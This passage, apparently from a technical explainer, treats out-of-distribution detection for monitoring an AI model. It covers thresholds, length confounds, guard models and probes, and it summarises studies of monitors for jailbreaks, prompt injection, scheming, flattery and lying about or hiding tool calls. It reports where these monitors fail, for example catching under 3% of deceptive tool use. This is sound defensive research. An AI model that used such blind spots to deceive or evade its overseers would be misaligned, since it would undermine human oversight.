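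| Method | Log of mean squared error | Typical error (nats) | After correction (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal classification | 12.37 | 485 | 84 |
| Time-derivative matching | 12.44 | 503 | 88 |
| Spatial classification | 12.28 | 464 | 96 |
| Denoising score matching | 16.39 | 3,620 | 167 |
| Joint, input or noise level changed | 10.31 | 173 | 46 |
| Joint, Gaussian noise added | 9.96 | 146 | 38 |
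| Joint, following the interpolant | 4.80 | 11 | 8 |
| Dual score matching | 3.73 | 6.5 | 5 |

The true log density varies by about 20 nats between samples of this distribution, so an error of 84 nats would obscure that variation, while an error of 8 nats would preserve part of the ranking. Dual score matching was the most accurate, but each training step took 0.70 seconds, compared with 0.36 for the joint method that follows the interpolant. Denoising score matching generated better-looking samples than the joint method despite having the least accurate energies, so sample quality is a poor guide to whether a model can rank inputs.

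The researchers also checked their explanation by following paths between samples from different groups. About 30% of the steps on temporal paths touched low-density regions, compared with 57% on spatial paths and 1% on joint paths. Both the temporal and spatial methods had larger errors in those regions.

On real images of digits, temporal classification reached only 7.01 bits per dimension, not much better than the 8 bits of a uniform guess over 256 brightness levels. The joint method reached 1.61, and 1.00 with an added denoising loss. On ImageNet64, a large set of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the joint method with the added loss reached 2.94, compared with 3.36 for dual score matching, a difference of about 5,200 bits per image. Both figures rely on estimated normalising constants, and an estimate that is too small makes a model look better than it is.

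The temporal method did slightly better than the joint method on a simplified molecule described by 15 coordinates, but much worse on larger ones. With 30 coordinates, its error in reproducing the distribution of molecular shapes in simulation was 3.14, compared with 0.17 for the joint method. With 66 coordinates, the errors were 5.95 and 0.71. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the growing mismatch between noise and data as dimensions are added. They don't claim that the joint method has an advantage in low dimensions when noise and data overlap well.

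They also acknowledge that their strongest results usually need the separate denoising loss, that the choice of perturbation relies on heuristics, and that energies trained by classification can have inaccurate gradients. None of their experiments uses text or tests OOD detection.

### What this would change in a detector

The law firm could apply the method to embeddings of its messages, which are continuous. For the text itself, it could replace Gaussian noise with blanked-out tokens, and a masked language model could fill some of them back in as the denoising step. The classification task only requires that the operator can compute the probability of each change in both directions. But the experiment with 100 groups had an unlimited supply of samples, while the firm has perhaps 10,000 messages.

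A better density estimate would help most with groups of different sizes, such as English and Swahili messages, because joint training can learn the groups' relative energies, which score matching leaves arbitrary. However, if one group is 100 times rarer than another of the same shape, its energy should be only 4.6 nats higher, which is smaller than the best typical errors in the table, 5 and 8 nats.

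Annealing would not help with choosing an outlier proxy to compare against. A proxy is still needed because even the exact density of familiar messages ranks some OOD inputs wrongly. A model with lower bits per dimension does not necessarily rank unfamiliar inputs better, because the measure is an average over familiar ones. On the ImageNet64 test set, the model gave its highest densities to images with sharp contours and its lowest to images with regular geometric patterns, a ranking that has more to do with texture than with subject.

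The joint method is accurate because it keeps its comparisons in regions with plenty of samples, but a detector must also score OOD inputs, many of which lie outside those regions. Yu and colleagues measured density errors on samples from the data distribution, so we can't infer from a small error there whether the energy is high for a question about a rash. If no noisy or clean training sample resembles that question, its energy depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

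The density chasm may also matter less for detection than for density estimation. A classifier whose log ratios are far too small can still separate clients' questions from random tokens. The difficult inputs resemble clients' messages in some respects but not others. Mixtures of clients' letters and random tokens don't include fluent questions on other topics, so adding more of them would teach the network little about the rash.

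A detector may work better with an outlier proxy, such as public questions about cooking, health and computers, at the noise end of the interpolant. Telescoping allows this because it needs only samples from both ends, and its logits then sum to the density ratio the firm wants. The joint method would need a different perturbation, since its noising step assumes Gaussian noise. With either method, the network would train on real medical questions at one end and legal ones at the other, instead of inferring the energy of a medical question from legal text and noise.

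## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

Whichever OOD score the law firm uses, it must choose a threshold above which it flags a message. It can set this threshold for a chosen false positive rate (FPR) using only familiar messages.

### Choosing the threshold

1. Set aside n familiar messages that played no part in training the detector.
2. Compute their OOD scores and sort them from highest to lowest.
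3. Choose a tolerable FPR, α, and round α(n + 1) down to a whole number k.
4. Use the k-th highest score as the threshold, and flag any new message that scores above it.

With 2,160 messages and an FPR of 1%, α(n + 1) is 21.61, so the threshold is the 21st highest score.

The chance that this rule flags a new familiar message is at most α. If the new message and the n held-out ones all come from the same source, the new message is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. Its score exceeds the k-th highest held-out score only if it ranks in the top k, which has a probability of at most k/(n + 1). Statisticians call this a conformal guarantee, and it holds for any score, even a useless one. However, k must be at least 1, so a 1% threshold needs at least 99 held-out messages.

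The guarantee holds on average over all the held-out samples the firm might have drawn, so the one it draws can give a rate that is too high or too low. MOOD, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, has 2,160 safe, familiar test conversations, of which about 22 score at or above a 1% threshold. For about 95% of samples of that size, the true FPR lies between 0.6% and 1.4%. With 300 held-out messages, the range is 0.2% to 2.4%. An operator with 2,160 conversations who wants to be 95% confident of staying below 1% should set the threshold at the 14th highest score instead of the 21st.

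All of this assumes that future familiar inputs resemble the held-out ones. The assumption fails if traffic changes after calibration, or if the firm reuses training messages for calibration. A tuned model predicts its training messages better than new ones, so they get low OOD scores and the threshold ends up too low. Messages from the same client also tend to have similar scores, so the firm should hold out whole clients instead of single messages.

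The guarantee covers familiar traffic as a whole, not each part of it. Swahili messages make up 6% of the firm's approved traffic, so a detector could flag one in six of them, flag nothing else, and still have an FPR of 1%. A separate threshold for Swahili would fix this, but setting it would require 99 held-out Swahili messages, and the firm would have to hold out about 1,650 messages in all.

### How many flags are right

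Suppose a million conversations include 100 bad ones, and a monitor catches 45% of the bad ones at a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 45 bad conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so about one flag in 223 is correct. If each flag takes two minutes to review, the staff will spend about 335 hours to find the 45 bad conversations.

For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the FPR would have to fall to 0.0045%. The firm would need more than 22,000 held-out messages to set that threshold, and raising the threshold would also reduce recall. The AUROC doesn't reflect these problems because it doesn't depend on how rare the bad conversations are.

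A flag should therefore trigger a response that uses few resources, such as a slower automatic check. If that check keeps 90% of the bad conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, about 40 bad and 100 harmless conversations remain, which a person can read in an afternoon. These numbers assume the two checks make unrelated errors. If both flag harmless conversations because they are in Swahili, the second check removes few of the first one's false alarms.

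### Comparing texts of equal length

A threshold can guarantee a low FPR but not a high recall, so the firm also has to test its detector on OOD inputs. These tests often accidentally measure something else, most commonly input length.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several scores computed from the internal activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. To control for length, he sorted the familiar and OOD texts together into up to ten bins by token count. He then drew equal numbers of familiar and OOD texts from each bin that contained both, and computed the AUROC on this sample. The table gives results for text-message spam and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

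| Score based on | Spam, all texts | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all texts | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of token activations and their drift between layers | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| Comparisons with familiar texts | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Jumps in distance from one layer to the next | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Distance in nine summary features | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

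The score in the first row mostly measured length, which made it look like the best spam detector of the four. The OOD messages were on average 2.34 times as long as the familiar ones, and matching reduced that ratio to 0.98. Matching can also improve a score's results, as in the third row, because a difference in length can hide a useful signal as well as create a false one.

Matching discards texts. For the nine-feature distance, only 30% of the spam data (118 messages) remained, so the matched figure describes only lengths that spam and ordinary messages share. Length can also be a legitimate clue if a firm's OOD inputs really are longer. But a word count would then work as well, and a detector that uses a language model should do better than a word count.

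### Useful features, backward rankings

Even when texts are the same length, a score can rank them backwards. The nine features in the last row of the table summarise how a text's representation changes across the network's layers, such as how much it turns from one layer to the next. Saghir used these features to measure each text's distance from the centre of 200 to 250 familiar texts, allowing for their spread. With ordinary tweets as the reference and hate speech as OOD, this distance had an AUROC of 0.444. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples with the same features reached 0.644 on the same tweets. The features therefore contained useful information, but the distance ranked the tweets backwards.

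The explanation starts from an identity for the average squared distance of a group of texts:

average squared distance = (ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + tr(PC)

Here μ is the centre of the reference texts and P is the inverse of their covariance. The group has centre ν and covariance C, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far the group's centre is from the reference centre, and the second measures how widely the group is spread. A tight group can therefore have a smaller average distance than a more spread-out group, even if its centre is farther away.

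Suppose familiar texts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one dimension, while OOD texts have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The average squared distance from zero is 1 for familiar texts and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for OOD texts. Ranking texts by their distance from zero gives an AUROC of about 0.41. Ranking them by the value itself, which a classifier could learn to do from labels, gives 0.67.

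The next table shows how the two terms differed between OOD and familiar texts in Saghir's held-out data, with lengths matched.

| OOD texts | Difference in centre term | Difference in spread term | Total | AUROC of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Toxic chat messages | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

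In all four cases the OOD centre is farther away. The ranking is backward for hate speech and toxic messages because those texts are much more similar to one another than the ordinary ones are. Likelihood models misranked the images of house numbers in the same way.

To test the explanation, Saghir stretched or shrank the OOD points around their own centre until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech and fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam, whose wide spread had made it easier to detect. This adjustment helps diagnose the problem, but it can't fix the detector because it requires knowing which texts are OOD. Reversing the score wouldn't fix the detector either, because it would then tend to rank jailbreaks and spam as less OOD than in-distribution texts.

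The reversal appeared again in two tests whose procedure Saghir fixed in advance, with an AUROC of 0.467 for toxic comments on news sites and 0.435 for ironic tweets. The held-out result for toxic chat messages was compatible with chance. The reversal did not clearly appear in any of ten further comparisons. Five of these had AUROCs clearly above chance, including 0.792 for encyclopaedia topics and 0.687 for news topics, and the other five were inconclusive. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

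Other scores fail on different datasets. At matched lengths, the average energy of the model's next-token logits had an AUROC of 0.607 on toxic chat messages but 0.338 on spam. Per-token perplexity had AUROCs of 0.591 and 0.298, respectively. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so both rank texts in the same order.) The distance to the nearest familiar texts showed the opposite pattern, with 0.336 on toxic messages and 0.925 on spam. An operator who tested on only one of these datasets would pick a detector that does worse than chance on the other.

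The perplexity result also bears on Zhang and colleagues' finding that plain likelihood detected text-message spam with an AUROC of 0.960. They used the total log-likelihood from a tuned model and didn't match lengths, whereas Saghir matched lengths and used a per-token average from an untuned model. The tests differ in several ways, but the gap between their results fits the suspicion that length accounted for much of the earlier test's high AUROC.

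### Failures left out of training

The important test of a monitor for harmful behaviour is whether it catches kinds of harm its developers didn't foresee. Ready-made guard models are hard to test this way because their training data covers most known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset, and had a language model write replies with a specified level of harmful intent. A second model then judged how harmful each reply was, which gave the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

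The researchers left seven kinds of failure out of the guard model's training data. A language model used as a judge checked samples of the data and found matches in at most 7.8% of conversations. The researchers attribute most of these matches to errors by the judge. In three of the seven test sets, only the assistant's reply is unusual, and the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. A detector therefore can't do well on these three just by recognising a new topic or dataset.

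They tested four types of OOD detector:

- An ensemble of five guard models, which takes the highest of their five scores. The hope is that at least one of them will object to an unfamiliar failure.
- The perplexity of the whole conversation under a language model tuned on the safe training conversations.
- The Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those on safe training conversations.
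- A language model tuned to follow instructions, which reads the conversation and reports how certain it is that the assistant behaved well.

Mahalanobis distances usually fall between 50 and 100, while a guard model's logits are much smaller, so adding the two directly would drown out the guard model. The researchers used a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ · OOD score

They set λ, which controls the OOD detector's influence, to the largest value that didn't reduce the guard model's recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% FPR. This rule requires no OOD examples, so the seven test sets stayed unseen.

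Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 55 gets a combined score of 1.5 and passes. A conversation with the same guard score but a distance of 95 gets 5.5, so the monitor flags it.

The table gives the share of each kind of failure that the monitors caught at a 1% FPR, using Gemma 2 9B.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
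|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool calls from the user | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Steering the user into harm | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
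| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published average rises from 38.8% to 45.7%, but it includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model was trained to recognise. For unfamiliar failures alone, the figure rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. The ensemble didn't help, because its five members made nearly the same judgements. Adding the instruction-tuned model's uncertainty to the guard score raised the published average to 41.2%.

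For deceptive tool use and insecure code, every method caught less than 20%, and the monitor with both detectors caught less than 3%. The researchers suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training set. If the guard model's training never required distinguishing successful tool calls from failed ones, its activations may not separate them, and a distance computed from those activations can't either.

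If the guard model alone flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its published average would rise to 44.1%, nearly as much as adding both detectors raises it. At a stricter FPR of 0.5%, adding both detectors raises the average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. The same comparison lists 44.8% instead of 45.7% for the guard model with both detectors at 1%. A slightly different set of 22 conversations above the threshold could also produce differences of this size.

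The benefit also varies with the model. For Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly better than the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. For the largest Gemma model, both detectors added only 0.4 percentage points. The researchers suspect that they trained that model with unsuitable settings.

Training the guard model on more kinds of failure helped more than either detector. When the researchers also trained it on six of the seven failures, it caught an average of 52% of the seventh. Part of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets. For instance, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To account for these similarities, the researchers trained a separate guard model on each failure and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models trained on the other failures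 flagged it. This caught an average of 47%, though six models also raise more false alarms than one. Training a single model on varied failures clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls, but it still caught only 1.9% of the insecure code.

### How averaging dilutes perplexity

Perplexity helped detect flattery but not deceptive tool use. It missed the tool use because the detector averages over every token in the conversation. In one test conversation, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Only a few tokens in that call are surprising, and the rest are ordinary markup.

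In a 400-token conversation with an average loss of 2 nats, five surprising tokens with a loss of 8 nats each raise the average only to 2.08. A flattering reply with 120 tokens at 3.5 nats each raises it to 2.45.

Replacing the average with another summary doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) compared the mean, maximum, total and several quantiles of such per-token values as signs of wrong answers to science and mathematics questions. No single summary was best for every model and benchmark. With GPT-OSS 20B on a set of mathematics problems, the average loss had an AUROC of 0.413, while the total loss had 0.907. The total grows with answer length, so it may mostly reflect that harder problems get longer answers. Wrong answers aren't the same as OOD inputs, but a firm that scores long conversations also has to choose a summary and should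 test several.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues compared their monitors on the 500 harmless Swahili conversations, at the thresholds that gave a 1% FPR on familiar ones.

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

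The monitor with the Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations but only 2.7% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about a tool. It measures how far the guard model's representation of a conversation is from those of familiar conversations, and a change of language increases that distance far more than a lie does. If 1% of a million conversations were harmless and in Swahili, this monitor would raise about 9,800 extra false alarms, about as many as it would raise on all the familiar conversations.

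Twenty examples can fix this because the distance depends on a covariance, which is calculated from squared deviations. Suppose that 50,000 familiar conversations have a variance of 1 in the direction that separates English from Swahili, and that Swahili lies 100 units away. Twenty Swahili conversations add 20 × 100² / 50,000 = 4 to the variance. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 2.2, so the distance of a Swahili conversation falls from 100 standard deviations to about 45.

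The same arithmetic is a reason to review the reference carefully, because twenty spam messages left in it could make later spam look familiar.

### Fitting a detector to safe text only

Ganguly and colleagues treat safety as OOD detection and do not use a guard model. Their method, T3, embeds each text with three ready-made encoders and computes four features of a new text for each encoder.

Two of the features compare the new text with the reference alone. T3 draws a ball around every reference text, just large enough to reach that text's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference. One feature is whether the new text falls inside any ball, and the other is how many balls contain it.

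The other two use a ball around the new text that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch of texts under test. T3 checks whether any reference texts fall inside this ball and counts how many do. The OOD score then comes from a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine fitted to the resulting twelve numbers for each safe text.

The ball around the new text amounts to an estimate of a density ratio. With n texts in the batch and m in the reference, the expected number of reference texts inside it is about

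(m/n) · k · p_in(x) / p_batch(x)

If m = n and k = 5, a text that is equally common in the batch and the reference set should have about five reference texts in its ball. A text that is twenty times as common in the batch should have 0.25 on average. The batch therefore serves as the outlier proxy.

This works well when OOD texts arrive in large numbers, as in a benchmark. It should work much less well for one offensive post in a batch with 999 client letters. The post's nearest neighbours are all letters, so its ball has to be large and may well include some reference texts. Removing the two batch features raised the reported error rate on four benchmarks from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. An operator who scores one message at a time should expect error rates closer to the higher range.

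The table gives results for the version with the support vector machine.

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Reported FPR at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% |
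| BeaverTails (harmful prompts) | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest (harmful prompts that resemble safe ones) | 0.580 | 87.6% |

T3 did best on social-media posts, which look least like the instructions in its reference data, and worst on harmful requests phrased as ordinary ones. On HH-RLHF, where the safe and harmful replies often differ by only a word or two, neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance.

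Despite its name, the last column probably doesn't measure the share of safe prompts flagged. One of the researchers' tests, with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks disguised as study questions, has a reported rate of 4.35%. That matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, another reported rate is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful test prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones.

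The figures are therefore probably the share of harmful texts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of the safe ones. If so, T3 catches 98% of the OffensEval posts at a 5% FPR, instead of 95% at 2%. This doesn't make it a worse detector, but a million safe messages would produce 50,000 false alarms instead of 20,000.

For the OR-Bench test, the researchers refitted T3 on 3,500 of the benchmark's safe prompts, so the result doesn't show that a detector fitted to general instructions would accept such prompts. They also report AUROCs of about 0.98 for toxic prompts in 14 languages, but they didn't separately test harmless prompts in each language. A detector that flagged everything in an unfamiliar language could score just as well, and the Swahili conversations in MOOD show that this can happen.

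### A checklist for reported results

- Find out where the familiar and the OOD test texts came from. If they came from different datasets, the detector may have learned to tell the datasets apart.
- Look for results at matched lengths, or at least a comparison with a plain word count.
- Check that the researchers fixed the direction of the score before they saw any OOD labels.
- Work out which error rate the paper reports, and how many familiar inputs lie above the threshold.
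- Multiply the rates by the expected traffic, and count the false alarms for each correct flag.
- Look up the worst result as well as the average, and check which test sets the average includes.
- Ask how often the detector flags harmless inputs that are merely unfamiliar.
- Make sure that the score of one input doesn't depend on the others in its batch, unless real traffic will arrive in similar batches.

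## Where coverage fails after release

A release test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to collect. After release, a detector also has to score inputs from sources that appeared in neither its training data nor its tests.

Estimating the density of familiar texts requires noise samples wherever those texts lie. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the familiar texts and the noise samples together must cover the regions where future inputs will lie. A detector can meet one of these requirements without the other. In regions with no samples of either kind, training doesn't determine the classifier's output, so the network extrapolates.

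### Far from the training samples

Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise follows one with mean 0 and variance 4. The noise covers the data well, and the correct logit is

log p_in(x) − log p_noise(x) = log 2 − 3x²/8

A threshold that flags 1% of familiar inputs lies at a logit of −1.8, which corresponds to x ≈ ±2.6. At x = 10 the correct logit is about −36.8, far below the threshold, so a correct detector flags that input. But only one noise sample in 1.7 million lies at least that far from zero, and familiar inputs practically never do. A training set with a million noise samples will probably contain none this far out.

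The output at x = 10 therefore depends on how the network is built. Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which make the output a series of connected straight segments. A radial basis function (RBF) network instead adds up bumps centred on the training points, so its output returns to zero far from them.

| | Logit at x = 10 | Flags the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct log ratio | −36.8 | Yes |
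| ReLU network, accurate up to x = 6 and straight beyond | −30.8 | Yes |
| RBF network | 0 | No |

Both networks could fit the training samples equally well, but the RBF network gives x = 10 the same score as an ordinary input at x = 1.36.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that moving an input far enough from the origin in almost any direction makes a ReLU classifier arbitrarily confident of one class, while an RBF classifier becomes equally unsure about all of them. They prefer the RBF classifier's behaviour for classifying objects. But for a detector that separates data from noise, being unsure means a logit of zero, which passes the threshold.

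A ReLU detector is safe only if it confidently classifies inputs far from its training data as noise. If the noise had been centred at 4 with a variance of 1, the correct logit would be 8 − 4x. An input at −10 would then get +48, and the detector would score it as more familiar than any real client's message.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images or to embeddings scaled to a fixed length, but the problem can still occur with both. When Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to assign low confidence to random noise images, the classifiers still assigned high confidence to some slightly altered versions of those images.

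Detection needs less precision than density estimation, so a logit of −10 would be good enough at x = 10. But detection requires the logit to be on the right side of the threshold over a much larger region.

Wider noise improves coverage but overlaps less with the data. With a variance of 100, about a third of the noise samples lie beyond 10. However, in 100 independent dimensions, the integral of √(p_in · p_noise) falls from about 10⁻⁵ for a variance of 4 to about 10⁻³⁵ for a variance of 100, creating a density chasm.

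A mixture of narrow and wide noise is a better compromise. In a one-dimensional test, Srivastava and colleagues added a third class drawn from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Most of its samples lie close to the centre, but about 6% lie more than 10 units away. The nearest equivalent for text is noise from many sources, some similar to clients' messages and some very different.

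### Future outliers resemble the noise

Suppose the law firm trained its detector against public questions about cooking, health and computers. In spring, people start pasting in tax forms and asking the assistant to complete them. The detector has learned to tell clients' questions from the public ones, but a form full of names, dates and sums may resemble a contract more than a recipe. The form gets a low OOD score, and the share of flagged messages doesn't change. The staff discover the problem from odd answers or by reading a random sample of unflagged messages.

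In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) show the effect on toy data whose familiar inputs form three clusters in a plane. A detector trained against outliers from 10 other clusters learned to reject points around those clusters but accepted points in other areas that contain no familiar inputs. A detector trained against outliers from 1,000 clusters did much better.

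Some methods assume that the collected outliers cover the whole boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, doubt that this is practical and synthesise additional outliers. For text, the clearest example of incomplete coverage is the misspelt spam that a base language model, used as a proxy for unfamiliar inputs, represented badly.

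### Familiar traffic stays the same

After a new tenancy law comes into force, clients who used to send two lines paste in their landlord's letter and ask for a table of deadlines. They are still the firm's clients asking legal questions, but their messages differ from those used to set the detector's threshold. The false positive rate climbs over several weeks, and reviewers mark nearly every flag as harmless.

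Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured shifts in user prompts in WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They used MAUVE, which compares the embeddings of two sets of texts and gives 1 for identical distributions and values near 0 for very different ones. They also tuned open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one group of prompts and tested them on another. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of a model tuned on prompts from the same group as the test.

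| Groups compared | MAUVE | Mismatched model loses | Mismatched model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | – | – |
| Earlier and later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different kinds of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

There is a modest loss over time, and it grew with the time between training and testing. The differences between users and regions are suspiciously lopsided. Heavy users often send the same template repeatedly, so the matched model may have trained on near copies of the test prompts. In the comparison over time, some of the matched model's data also came from the earlier months, which reduces the measured difference.

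The table also suggests that the size of a shift is a poor predictor of how much it hurts performance. By MAUVE, text from different kinds of user is slightly more alike than text from different months, yet models mismatched by user type lost about twice as often as models mismatched by month.

Perplexity barely reflected any of these shifts. Seegmiller and Preum suspect the models were pretrained on so much text that they could still predict the new prompts well. An operator who watches only a tuned model's average loss could therefore miss a large change in traffic.

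OOD scores can't detect concept drift, in which the right answer to an input changes but the input stays the same. *Drift Happens* (2026) distinguishes this from covariate drift, in which the inputs change, and label drift, in which some categories become more common. For example, if a new law changes the notice period for tenants, the question "How much notice must my landlord give me?" gets the same OOD score before and after the change, even though the model's answer is now out of date.

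### Lengths and formats stay the same

Suppose a client uploads a 300-page bundle of documents with one strange request on page 212. At that length, the trade-off between averaging token scores and taking their maximum becomes severe.

The best evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs. The long test inputs were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

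| How the probe combines tokens | Harmless long inputs flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over averages of ten neighbouring tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% |

On short, ordinary prompts, all five probes flagged about 1% or less, so a test on short text would not have revealed the problem with long inputs. These probes learned from labelled attacks and are not OOD detectors, but the same choice of how to combine scores applies to any detector that uses scores from many tokens. Training on long inputs solved the problem at 22 times the training cost. Averaging over short windows worked nearly as well without long training inputs. When a detector has this problem, its flag rate depends on input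 length, so an operator can check for it by plotting flag rate against length.

Changes in format are more abrupt. If the firm's case-law database switches its replies from plain text to a new markup, the detector may flag every lookup from then on. A jump in the flag rate on the day of a software release is a good sign of a format change. A new language has the same effect, as the harmless Swahili conversations showed.

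A detector also has more chances to raise a false alarm when an assistant calls tools. If it checks the conversation after each of ten tool calls, with a 5% false positive rate per check and independent errors, a harmless conversation has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one false alarm. The firm should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each conversation rather than the scores from single checks.

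A threshold may not carry over to new tasks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read an agent's activations after a tool had returned text with planted instructions. Thresholds meant to give false alarms on 10% of cases gave them on 18.7% and 20.0%. One monitor ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.922, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions. The test had few cases and was deliberately severe, since each case consisted of ten attempts and a single alarm counted against the monitor.

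### The features keep the difference that matters

Many detectors score an embedding φ(x) instead of the text x. If two texts have the same embedding, the detector gives them the same score, however good the noise it was trained against.

A tenant in Edinburgh asks the firm, which practises English law, how to get her deposit back. An encoder trained to group texts by topic places her message among hundreds of familiar questions about deposits. Scottish law has different rules, but the word that shows she is in Scotland may hardly affect the embedding. No score changes, and the firm first learns of the problem from a complaint about a wrong answer.

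Li and colleagues found a related problem in image classifiers, whose features can capture the difference between familiar and OOD images but obscure it with irrelevant differences. For each OOD collection, they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated it from the familiar images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped most with one collection made detection worse on two others, textures and wildlife photographs, so an operator can't choose the right directions without knowing which outliers will appear.

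### The monitored model stays the same

If the supplier of a law firm's assistant replaces the model overnight, a detector that reads the model's activations will receive numbers with a different meaning, even though every client writes as before.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random drift to the embeddings of small Qwen models, which classifiers used to recognise toxic comments. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of errors had a confidence above 0.8. A chart of average confidence would have shown a dip, but would not have made the severity of the failure obvious.

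The experiment provides less evidence about small updates than the paper suggests. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a length of about 0.6, which turns an embedding of length one by about 31 degrees. The paper describes this drift as a turn of about one degree. The researchers also acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation.

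In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured the angle between a prompt's activations and the main direction of variation among 200 ordinary prompts. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, harmful prompts had an average angle of 1.80 radians, compared with 1.17 for ordinary ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B the order was reversed, with 1.34 for harmful prompts and 1.82 for ordinary ones. A rule that flags large angles would work on the first model but rank prompts backward on the second.

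Llorente-Saguer refitted a score that flagged unusual angles in either direction to each version of both models, and its AUROC was at least 0.937 on all of them. The harmful and ordinary prompts came from different datasets, which probably raised the AUROC. Within each family, the order stayed the same from the base model to its tuned versions, so tuning the same model further may disturb a detector less than switching to a new model.

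A base-to-tuned ratio computed on a separate pair of small models avoids the problem, since its scores don't depend on the deployed model.

All of these detectors also assume that nobody chooses inputs to evade them. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of such attempts.

### What theory can guarantee

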